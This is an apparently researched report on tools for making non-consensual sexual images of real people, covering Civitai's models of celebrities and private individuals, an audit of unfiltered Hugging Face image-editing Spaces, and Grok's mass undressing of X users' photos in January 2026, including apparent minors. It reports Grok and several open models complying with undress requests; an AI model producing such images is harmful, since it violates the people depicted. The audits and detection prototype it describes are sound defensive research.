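The same method that teaches a model to draw a fictional fox can teach it a real person's face. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute analysed the files' metadata (names, tags, descriptions and download counts) to find out how many models of real people were available. They chose not to generate any pictures because that would have meant making deepfakes of people without their consent.

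Civitai had 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, about 430 times per model on average. Four in five of the models were LoRAs. Some depicted people who were not famous. More than 1,000 carried tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

A small group of users uploaded many of the models. One user had uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Banning the most active uploaders, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, could therefore reduce the supply considerably, at least until they opened new accounts.

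In a separate analysis, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 models of real people, of which 96% depicted women. On Civitai, models of women accounted for more than 98% of this group's downloads.

| Models of real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Among Stable Diffusion versions | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
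| Among Flux versions | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between the sites. The researchers examined only LoRAs on Civitai, the kind of file people most often use to depict a real person, but they included other kinds of models on Hugging Face. They also had to use different minimum download counts because the sites publish different statistics.

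Metadata does not record what people did with a model after downloading it. One person may have made thousands of pictures and another none. Some downloads may have been for harmless jokes or fan art. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", while only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw". These tags suggest a sexual purpose in some cases, but they do not measure how many explicit pictures people made.

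These figures could easily understate the problem. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to advertise a model for that purpose. But the ban applied mainly to pictures on the site, and Hawkins and colleagues found that a model of a real person did not strictly break the rules if its example pictures were tame. The count also leaves out models that people shared privately or uploaded without the "Celebrity" tag.

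*Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) analyses a dataset of more than 40 million images and over 230,000 models on Civitai. It reports a disproportionate rise in adult content, a significant number of models intended to imitate real people, and a strong influence of internet subcultures on the tools people make and the resulting images. If the 230,000 models and the Oxford count covered the same period, about 15% of the models on the site would have had the "Celebrity" tag. This is only a rough estimate because the two teams collected their data separately.

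Attention may encourage creators to make harmful models even when the models earn them little money. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier study of 87,000 Civitai models, which found that creators of abusive material often became more prominent on the site. One creator interviewed by Kang and colleagues, who said that "ethics are boring", attributed sexually offensive models to audience demand.

### What people asked for

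Bounties are better evidence of users' intentions than downloads are, because requesters have to describe what they want. By September 2024, more than half of each week's new bounties were for mature content, a category that includes graphic violence as well as nudity.

Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 bounties for depictions of real people, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for depictions of women and 31 for depictions of men. Most of the women were public figures, particularly actresses, but some bounties targeted people outside public life. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, published when Civitai launched the feature, reports at least one bounty for a person with no significant public presence online. In another case, users questioned the ethics of a request, and the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife, but the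 site gave her no way to confirm that she had agreed.

In a notice on some of these bounties, Civitai asked people to make only non-commercial pictures suitable for work and told the person depicted how to request removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 ordinary requests but only 58.3% of the 24 explicit ones. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few explicit requests, and four more notices would have raised the second figure to 75%. The rules already prohibited explicit depictions of real people, so Civitai should have removed all 24 explicit requests, with or without a notice.

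Whether a request is explicit also matters less when the product is a LoRA. A creator can fulfil an ordinary request for a model of an actress, and anyone who downloads the file can then use it to make explicit pictures of her, because the notice has no effect on them.

In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for depictions of real people. Such requests continued to appear, and Ghosh and colleagues still found some when they wrote their paper. The ban also left tens of thousands of finished models on the site.

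The company enforced its rules on children more actively. It used Amazon's image recognition software to detect forbidden pictures and promised to ban anyone who uploaded them. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making photorealistic pictures of minors. They report that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. The company could therefore act against models as well as pictures when it considered a subject unacceptable.

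### How payment firms changed the rules

Civitai quickly changed its policy on real people when it risked losing the ability to take card payments. In April 2025, pressure from payment firms led it to ban depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The company also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with it.

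Removing the financial reward probably did little to discourage creators. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that "Celebrity" models had earned roughly $1,500 in tips in total, or about 4 cents per model. The site had much more to lose, because it sold Buzz and memberships.

The April changes did not satisfy the card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai announced on 19 May that card payments would stop four days later, after which users could not buy Buzz or start memberships by card. LA Weekly attributes the decision to the processor's discomfort with explicit AI content in general, including pictures of fictional people.

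On 22 May, the day before the payments stopped, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. The ban covered celebrities and private individuals, even in images rated PG. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and gives the end of that week as the deadline.

Civitai also cited new regulation in the United States and Europe as a reason, besides payment, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The US Take It Down Act, which became law that month, makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent. The Act does not explain why Civitai also removed a PG-rated portrait of a politician or why it had to finish within a week, but the payment partners' demand explains both.

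In this case, payment firms achieved in about a month what journalists and researchers had failed to achieve since 2023. They did not have to prove that a particular picture had harmed anyone, and Civitai could not easily operate without them. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes payment firms and hosting sites as important points for stopping the spread of tools for making abusive images, and argues for stricter regulation of both.

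The disadvantage is that payment firms act in their own commercial interests. A processor that wants to avoid risk has little reason to distinguish between an abusive model and a harmless one. One creator in Kang and colleagues' study made a model for football memes from pictures of players, and thought a ban on depicting real people would unfairly restrict humour. He and other users had no part in the negotiations with the payment partners. A payment firm can also change its policy for reasons unrelated to harm, so this protection may not last.

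### Where the models went

Some creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July 2025, Tensor.Art temporarily restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also under pressure from payment firms, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports. Other users re-uploaded models to Hugging Face, although its policy prohibited depictions of people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* puts the number there at over 5,000, about one-seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai.

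Some of the trade may have moved to internet forums. Medeiros and colleagues observed a brief rise in discussion of models and related files on one forum in July and August 2025, and suggest that the Civitai ban may have contributed. Their data began on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they could not compare discussion before and after it. They also quote a forum user who could not find models of two celebrities. The ban evidently made some models harder to obtain, though it did not eliminate them.

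Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured how models circulate among eight sites, using data up to 31 May 2026. They found 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. This broad definition includes legal pornography and models that copy protected characters, as well as deepfakes. They counted each version and each copy separately.

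About 41% of these models had copies on more than one site. Another 12% had already been banned from their original site but remained available elsewhere. Archiving began almost immediately after some rule changes. Many models appeared on an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

Civitai was still the largest host in 2026, with 10,678 of the 23,947 models, or about 45%. Across all eight sites, Wang and colleagues classified only 935 as models of real people, compared with the 34,439 that the Oxford researchers had found on Civitai alone. The removals probably explain much of this difference. But Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords and used a language model to judge the descriptions, so they would have missed a model whose page gave only a person's name.

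Civitai therefore remains important for adult and other restricted models, but its rules now ban the models of real people that had attracted the most criticism. GYIBB's September 2026 summary mentions a login requirement for adult content and a recent "split" of the site, which some hobbyists welcomed. These are users' impressions and do not show how well Civitai enforces its rules.

### How creators see their responsibility

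All 19 creators in Kang and colleagues' study recognized that models for explicit and exploitative pictures can cause harm. Twelve wanted sites to take decisive action against such models. The other seven objected to strict rules, mainly because they could not be sure that their own models were safe. They had not trained the base model and could not control how other people used the models they made.

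Some creators tried to reduce the risk by testing models first. One had found harmful models while looking for ones to combine, so she began testing other people's models before using them. Another tried several models with particular prompts and chose the safest as a starting point. These checks can find obvious problems, but neither creator had a reliable way to show that a model was safe.

A creator of realistic portraits accepted responsibility for building his model ethically, but thought that "users should be responsible how they use it". This division is reasonable for a general portrait model, which has many harmless uses. It is less convincing for a model of one identifiable woman who never agreed to it, because the creator's choice to make the model exposes her to abuse. Another interviewee found that people had used his model for pornography against his wishes, and he could not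 stop them.

Many creators paid more attention to their communities' norms than to the sites' rules, which they considered vague. Some private groups expelled members who copied another person's model or failed to give credit. These groups were less strict about models that could make explicit pictures, unless the pictures harmed a member. Such norms protect creators from each other but give little protection to outsiders whose faces appear in models.

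Creators also applied different standards to their own work and to other people's. Several wanted legal ownership of their models and a way to trace how others used them, yet some had trained on artists' pictures without confirming the licences. They argued that combining many pictures produced something original.

The interviewees may be more conscientious than most. They volunteered for a study about responsible development, and the researchers noticed in pilot interviews that people tended to give socially acceptable answers. Someone who had uploaded hundreds of celebrity models would have had less reason to take part.

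### One LoRA from training to misuse

Suppose a hobbyist in early 2025 trained a LoRA of a little-known video streamer on photographs from her public account, then uploaded it to Civitai with a few ordinary portraits as examples. A stranger downloaded it and used it to make explicit pictures of her.

The developer of the base model could not have known about the streamer. If the LoRA added only her face, the developer might still have stopped the stranger by filtering the training data or training the model against explicit requests, unless somebody else had already published an add-on that restored the missing content.

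The creator was the only person in the chain who knew exactly where the photographs came from. They could have prevented this LoRA from existing by asking the streamer for permission and abandoning the project if she refused. Keeping the file private would have stopped strangers from using it. A request not to make explicit pictures would have achieved much less, because nothing in the file would enforce it.

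Civitai had no influence over the training. In Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, Civitai points out that it hosts other people's models and so has no training data of its own to clean. But it could have required proof of consent before accepting a model of a real person, or rejected all such models, as it did a few months later. The average "Celebrity" model had about 430 downloads, so stopping one at upload could have kept it from hundreds of people.

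If the stranger had used Civitai's own generator, Civitai could also have blocked the prompt or the picture, as could a supplier that ran the generator for it. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an earlier arrangement in which OctoML received users' prompts and generated the pictures on rented Amazon servers. Both companies introduced new safeguards after 404 Media reported on abuse of the service.

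The payment firm would probably never have heard of the streamer, since it handled purchases of Buzz and did not review individual models. But it could have required a consent rule as a condition of its service from the beginning. By the time payment partners demanded such a rule in May 2025, the stranger already had the file. The demand could still protect people depicted in models that had not yet spread, and make the streamer's model harder for others to find.

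The stranger chose to make the explicit pictures and bears the most direct blame for them. Refusing to make them would have prevented this abuse, but would not have stopped anyone else who had downloaded the LoRA. If the stranger shared the pictures, the US Take It Down Act could apply, but it does not hold the people who supplied the tools responsible in the same way.

The streamer could have asked Civitai at any time to remove the model, but she would first have had to learn that it existed. If someone had copied it to another site, she would have had to find that copy and make a new request.

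## Hugging Face: open models run on a company's servers

Someone who downloads a model from Civitai needs a computer that can run it. Hugging Face, which hosts models of every kind, lets people avoid this through Spaces, which are small web apps, usually demonstrations of AI models, that users build and Hugging Face runs. Visitors open a Space in a browser, and most require no coding or installation, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. By July 2026, Hugging Face had 1.5 million Spaces and 2.9 million models.

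Many Spaces use open models that anyone could run at home without a filter. But the images people upload to a Space and the ones they get back pass through servers Hugging Face operates. The company could therefore do much of what OpenAI does with ChatGPT, if it chose to and found a workable method.

### How a Space works

To make a Space, a creator picks a name, decides who can see the Space and chooses a toolkit, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*. Options include Gradio, which makes it easy to build a simple app around a model, and Docker, which can package almost any software. The creator then adds code that loads a model and handles visitors' requests.

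A visitor who wants to remove the background from a photograph of a chair uploads the photograph and types an instruction. The creator's code passes both to the model, which runs on Hugging Face's hardware, and the edited picture appears in the browser. Graphics processors are the expensive part, but many Spaces share a pool of them. Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* describes how the company assigns processors to Spaces as needed. Visitors can use these Spaces for free.

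| | ChatGPT | A Space | A model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | OpenAI | The Space's creator | The user |
| Who operates the computer | OpenAI | Hugging Face | The user |
| Who adds filters | OpenAI | The creator, if anyone | The user, if anyone |
| Who can shut it down | OpenAI | The creator or Hugging Face | The user |

A Space stops working for everyone once Hugging Face removes it, unlike a downloaded model. Someone else can still build a similar Space from the same model or run the model at home, but casual visitors lose easy access.

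A Space can also give beginners better pictures than they would get at home, because its creator has chosen the settings and Hugging Face supplies the hardware. Visitors depend on the creator to keep the Space working and unchanged, but they can save copies of the code and weights if both are public.

### Few filters in the code

On 28 July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Spaces by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026). They examined the creators' code, tested what the models could do and recorded what people asked for.

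The code review started with the most-liked Spaces in 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 per task. A language model, GLM-5.2, then checked the code of those that produced images or video for any moderation. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face from Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

Only 3% of the Spaces, or about 15, checked the finished picture or video, and their creators typically used Stable Diffusion's optional safety classifier. No Space checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

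Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that the language model may have misread some of the code. The review also covered only code written by the Space's creator, so it would miss limits trained into the model or a filter on another company's server that handled the Space's requests. The 3% figure shows how rarely creators added their own check. It does not mean that the other 97% would all produce harmful pictures, and some may have performed tasks for which a check would make little difference.

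### What the models did when asked

Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves could not produce intimate images or had been trained to refuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model one plain instruction to undress the person in a picture, using AI-generated pictures to avoid harming anyone real. Seven of the nine models complied.

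The researchers did not try to disguise the request, so it was about as easy as possible for a safeguard to catch. The two models that did not comply might have done so if the request had been worded differently. But nine models are a small sample, chosen because visitors were likely to find them, so the result is weak evidence about the millions of others on the site. A single attempt also cannot show how often each model would comply.

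Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. But AI Forensics did not run the same test on them, and the two chatbots' safeguards also sometimes fail.

### A week of requests

To learn what people wanted from image-editing Spaces, AI Forensics set up its own and recorded the requests for a week. The Spaces generated no pictures and showed every visitor a generic error message. The researchers did not advertise the Spaces for sexual content, and a notice told visitors not to submit personal information or material to which they had no rights. The researchers stored only what users submitted, without account names or IP addresses.

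After removing duplicates, Bouchaud and Semenzin had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They classified the requests with Gemma 4, a Google model that interprets text and pictures, and checked some of its decisions by hand. They report most results as percentages of other percentages, so the table converts them into approximate numbers.

| Requests | Share as published | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
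|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 1,081 | 100% |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 | 73% |
| To undress or sexualize the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, with a woman pictured | 95% of those 655 | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |

*Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a later technical note, gives a lower figure for children, "up to 4.5%". Most of the gap arises because the 6.7% is a share of sexual requests, while the later figure seems to be a share of all requests. But the original figure implies 53 of 1,081 requests, or 4.9%, whereas 4.5% would be about 49 requests. The note does not explain this difference, which could come from a correction or a different way of counting doubtful cases. Either share of all requests, 4.9% or 4.5%, means that roughly one request in 20 sought sexual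 images of a child.

Recognizable people, such as celebrities, appeared in only 3.6% of all requests, whereas people had made tens of thousands of models of celebrities on Civitai. The difference makes sense because training a LoRA requires a set of photographs, while an editing model needs only one, so a classmate or colleague with a single picture online can become a target. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real rather than AI-generated.

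The researchers consider 73% a lower bound for the share of explicit requests that such Spaces receive, because they did not market theirs as sexual. That is plausible for Spaces that openly offer nudity, but less certain for an ordinary photo editor. People whom ChatGPT has refused have a reason to look for an open model, while someone who wants to remove a background has many other options. The error message may also have raised the figure, because visitors who thought the tool had misunderstood them could reword their requests, and each new version might survive the removal of duplicates. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record visitors' identities, so nobody can tell whether the requests came from 1,000 people or 100.

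The results still help in deciding whether a filter is worth its mistakes. Suppose a filter caught 90% of attempts to undress or sexualize someone and wrongly blocked 10% of everything else. Of these 1,081 requests, it would stop about 590 such attempts and wrongly block about 43 others. The filter could therefore be easy to justify on an image-editing Space, even if it would annoy many customers of a general chatbot, where such attempts are probably much rarer. The real rate of mistakes might be higher than 10%, because about 134 of the other requests were also sexual and some of those may have been legitimate.

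### Testing what a Space can do

After the audit, some people objected that Hugging Face could not moderate Spaces because they run whatever code their creators write. In August 2026, AI Forensics responded with a prototype that tests Spaces by using them much as a visitor would. The prototype finds image-editing Spaces and checks whether they can undress the person in a picture.

In this test, Bouchaud and Faddoul check whether the output is sexual and whether it preserves the identity of the person in the original picture. A nudity detector alone would not be enough, because a picture is non-consensual intimate imagery only if it shows a real, identifiable person who did not agree to it. AI Forensics does not object to sexual images as such, and a Space that draws nude fictional characters may harm nobody.

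Face-recognition software can make the second comparison. It typically turns each face into a list of numbers, or vector, so that two photographs of the same person give similar vectors. If u represents the face in the original picture and v the face in the output, a common measure of similarity is:

s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The closer s is to 1, the more alike the faces are. A tester chooses a threshold, t, and flags the Space if the output is sexual and s is at least t. The test does not flag a Space that returns a nude with a stranger's face, because s is low, or one that returns the original person fully clothed, because the picture is not sexual even though s is high.

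Bouchaud and Faddoul admit that the threshold is arbitrary. If it is too low, the test will flag pictures of people who merely look similar, and if it is too high, it will miss pictures in which the editing has slightly changed the victim's face. Sexual content is also hard to define, since some visitors to the group's Spaces asked for degrading pictures in which the woman stayed dressed. The test also needs an original picture to compare against, so it cannot detect a model that can already generate a celebrity's face without one. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition, but note that 96% of the requests for intimate images on their Spaces involved people who were not public figures.

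Software cannot tell from two similar faces whether the person consented, since an adult may be editing their own photograph. The prototype therefore identifies Spaces that could be used for abuse, not what a particular visitor intends. That may be enough for a host deciding which Spaces need a safeguard, because a Space that will undress anyone in an uploaded picture cannot check consent either.

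Automated testing is feasible for many Spaces because they use Gradio, a toolkit with a built-in interface that lets other programs send requests to an app. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83%, or about 46, used Gradio. The others would need a different method. AI Forensics reports that its prototype found several Spaces that could undress people, but it does not say exactly how many or give the prototype's error rate. Hugging Face would also have to repeat the tests, because a creator can change a Space's code after it has passed.

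### Could Hugging Face filter everything?

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback. Hugging Face's public response is known mainly from a WIRED article that Hassan cites in the letter. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

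The prototype does not disprove this, because it sends a few test pictures to a Space, whereas a platform-wide filter would have to recognize and check every visitor's prompt and picture. The creator of a Docker Space, for instance, can decide how the data is arranged, so Hugging Face's computers may handle it without identifying which part is a photograph. Scanning every picture would also reduce privacy for people who use Spaces for legitimate work.

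Hugging Face could do more without a universal filter. It could test the most popular image-editing Spaces, require a filter on those that fail, and suspend the ones whose creators refuse. It could also require a filter on any Space that uses its free graphics processors. These measures would miss some Spaces and push some users elsewhere, but they would protect people from the tools that are easiest to find and use.

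The creators of Spaces can prevent abuse most simply, by adding a filter to their own code, but they may be hobbyists who wanted to demonstrate a model and never considered abuse. Hugging Face knows less about each app but has more resources, and it supplies the computing power the apps need to run. Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that the company should moderate the tools and images better, not that it is their source. Their argument seems reasonable, since Hugging Face both runs the tools and ranks them for visitors.

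### Rules that depend on complaints

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that the company had also changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about models that Australians were using to make child sexual exploitation material. People who upload models must now take steps to reduce the risk of such use. If Hugging Face learns that someone has broken this rule, it has to act or risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

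The added duty covers child exploitation and terrorist material, so it does not require uploaders to take similar steps against intimate images of adults. Hugging Face also has little to enforce under it until a user or staff member notices a violation.

The Oxford researchers had found far fewer models of real people on Hugging Face than on Civitai, but the number on Hugging Face grew after Civitai's ban. Journalists have often been the ones to notice such models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 its journalists sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of them and left others online. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report what they found.

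Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user with more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, but Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. The company did not reply to Transformer before publication.

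Complaints work even less well for Spaces. A LoRA of a particular woman may have her name on its page, but a picture made in a Space can go straight to the person who requested it. She may not learn of the picture until that person shares it, and even then she may be unable to tell which Space produced it. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository, the collection of files behind a model or Space, opens a public discussion. This could draw more attention to a tool for making abusive images, though Hugging Face also accepts reports by email.

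### After the audit

Two days after the audit appeared, Hassan wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviewed Spaces, how many could produce non-consensual intimate images, how many it had removed and what prevented it from filtering them. Hassan also asked the company to explain the separate roles of the host, the Space's creator and the model's developer. Hassan wanted answers by 20 August, but it is not clear whether Hugging Face gave any.

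ConductAtlas recorded no change to Hugging Face's content policy between 22 August and 21 October 2026. The company could have improved its moderation without rewriting the policy, but outsiders would need to repeat the audit to find out. Its enforcement in another area was still uneven that autumn. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that the company removed a language model marketed for cyberattacks in October but left similar ones online, and did not answer questions about the difference. Stokel-Walker considers the issue more pressing now that NVIDIA has bought Hugging Face.

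*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. The outcome of the French referral is unclear. On 30 July, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission said it was examining the audit and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. AI Forensics took no position on whether Hugging Face had broken the law. The EU's specific ban on AI systems for making such images was not due to apply until December.

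## Grok: a closed service with permissive rules

To filter every Space, Hugging Face would have to monitor apps that other people wrote. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a simpler task with its chatbot, Grok, because it controlled the image generator and set its rules. xAI also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Grok posted pictures from its own account. Yet around New Year 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs just by asking.

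### Editing other people's photographs

In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any picture on the site with Grok in one click. They could also reply to someone's post, mention Grok and describe the change they wanted. Grok then posted the result publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to 29 December. Interest grew further on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok pictures on X between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

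Much of this activity took place under other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 messages that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the messages asked for a picture. Some teenagers had asked Grok for a harmless edit of their own photograph, and other users then replied with requests for sexualized versions. In one such thread, Grok complied with every request that Bouchaud lists.

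A person doing this with a model from Civitai needed the right files, some technical skill and somewhere to share the result. Grok required no files or technical skill, and it posted the picture where the victim and her friends might see it.

### The paywall, the bans and the new limits

X's first restriction, on 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. Paying users are also easier to identify, which may deter some people. But the paywall did not change the kinds of images Grok would generate, and X now charged for the disputed function. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that regulators in several countries were unimpressed.

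Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 and 11 January, without waiting for X to go further. A national block is a blunt measure, since it also stops people from using the chatbot for homework or translation. But governments can at least block a hosted service, because people have to reach it over the internet, while a block would not affect a model already on a home computer.

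On 14 January, X announced technical restrictions to stop anyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's X account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to a report by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, X also promised to "geoblock" pictures of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing for all Grok and X users in places where making them was illegal. X did not make clear which places it meant.

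A geoblock depends on the user's location, so it only partly protects the person in the picture. If Britain forbids such an edit and another country allows it, a user in that other country could still alter a photograph of a woman in Britain.

After the restrictions on X took effect, Grok largely ignored requests there for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual pictures in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the pictures available there were far more explicit than those on X and included full nudity and sexual acts.

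### Three million pictures in 11 days

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualized images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which also tested election images in 2024. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualized images of people. Applying that share to all 4.6 million pictures gives an estimated total of 3 million, or 190 a minute.

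CCDH used software to find images of children, then manually checked that the person was clearly under 18. It found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

A random sample of this size gives little room for chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error for a share p in a sample of n pictures is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/20,000) ≈ 0.0066

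That is about 0.7 percentage points in either direction, or about 30,000 pictures out of 3 million. The estimate for children is less precise in relative terms because it is based on only 101 pictures. The same formula gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged pictures that really are sexualized, with recall (R), the share of sexualized pictures that the tool flags, as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). When P and R are equal, false alarms and missed pictures cancel out in the total. But a tool with perfect recall and only 90.5% precision would also score 95%, and the true share of sexualized pictures would then be about 59%. If precision were perfect and recall were 90.5%, the true share would be about 72%.

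The definition probably affects the estimate most. CCDH counted pictures that showed people in sexual positions or situations, sexual fluids, or people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would therefore count if it looked like a photograph. If a quarter of the 3 million pictures showed only ordinary swimwear, a narrower definition would remove 750,000 of them, about 25 times the sampling error. But a definition that left out all swimwear would miss pictures that put a stranger in a bikini without her consent, which can be serious harassment.

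CCDH could not separate these cases because it did not analyse the prompts or the original pictures. It did not estimate how many people had consented, or how many of the originals were already sexualized. Bouchaud found that most requests to Grok appeared under other people's posts, which suggests that consent was often missing. But that finding covers questions as well as picture requests, and the author of a post is not always the person pictured.

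Later accounts sometimes claim more than the data support. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) refers to millions of non-consensual images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 pictures as child sexual abuse material. CCDH calls them sexualized images that appear to depict children, a category that includes swimwear, and it took steps to avoid viewing abuse material. Some of the pictures may well be illegal, but CCDH did not judge whether they were.

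### Comparing the estimates

Conger and colleagues and Bouchaud measured the same flood in different ways.

| Estimate | Dates of the pictures | Number examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
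| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in the pictures and another to judge whether the content was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their 41% figure, applied to all 4.4 million pictures, gives about 1.8 million, which they consider conservative.

Excluding men could explain about half the gap between 65% and 41%. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualized pictures, women and girls would account for about 53 of the 65 percentage points. A stricter judgement of what is sexual could explain much of the rest.

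Bouchaud's sample is the least complete of the three, as the report acknowledges, and it includes several days before the surge. About 2% of its images, or roughly 400, showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualized. A manual check found 30 pictures of young women or girls in minimal clothing, compared with CCDH's 101 in a sample of the same size.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that on a single day in early January, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found Grok producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed pictures an hour. This hourly estimate and the estimates in the millions are close enough to leave little doubt about the order of magnitude, though none of them measures the number of victims.

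Conger and colleagues compare these totals with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because many of Grok's pictures were milder than pornographic videos. But people had to seek out MrDeepfakes, whereas Grok's pictures appeared on a general social network.

Researchers could make these estimates only because Grok posted its pictures in public. This humiliated victims further, but it also exposed the scale of the problem. Nobody outside the company can similarly sample what people make privately in the Grok app.

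### Same model, different rules

When Grok gained an image generator in August 2024, it used FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs. xAI introduced its own model, Aurora, that December, so FLUX did not generate the pictures of January 2026.

In 2024, someone could use FLUX.1 through Grok or download a version of it and run it at home. The model's abilities were much the same either way, but Grok's rules applied only to people using it through Grok.

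The same distinction applies to Grok, which in January 2026 refused most requests for bikini images on X while producing nudity in its app. The company had applied stricter rules on X than in the app, so a technical inability to refuse cannot explain the difference.

Permissive rules do not have to lead to abuse of real people. A service could let adults make nude pictures of fictional characters and still refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. Grok had long been more permissive than its competitors and had accepted all fifteen of the Tow Center's requests for images of public figures at a protest. The one-click feature combined this permissiveness with easy access to other people's photographs.

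### Where central control helped, and where it did not

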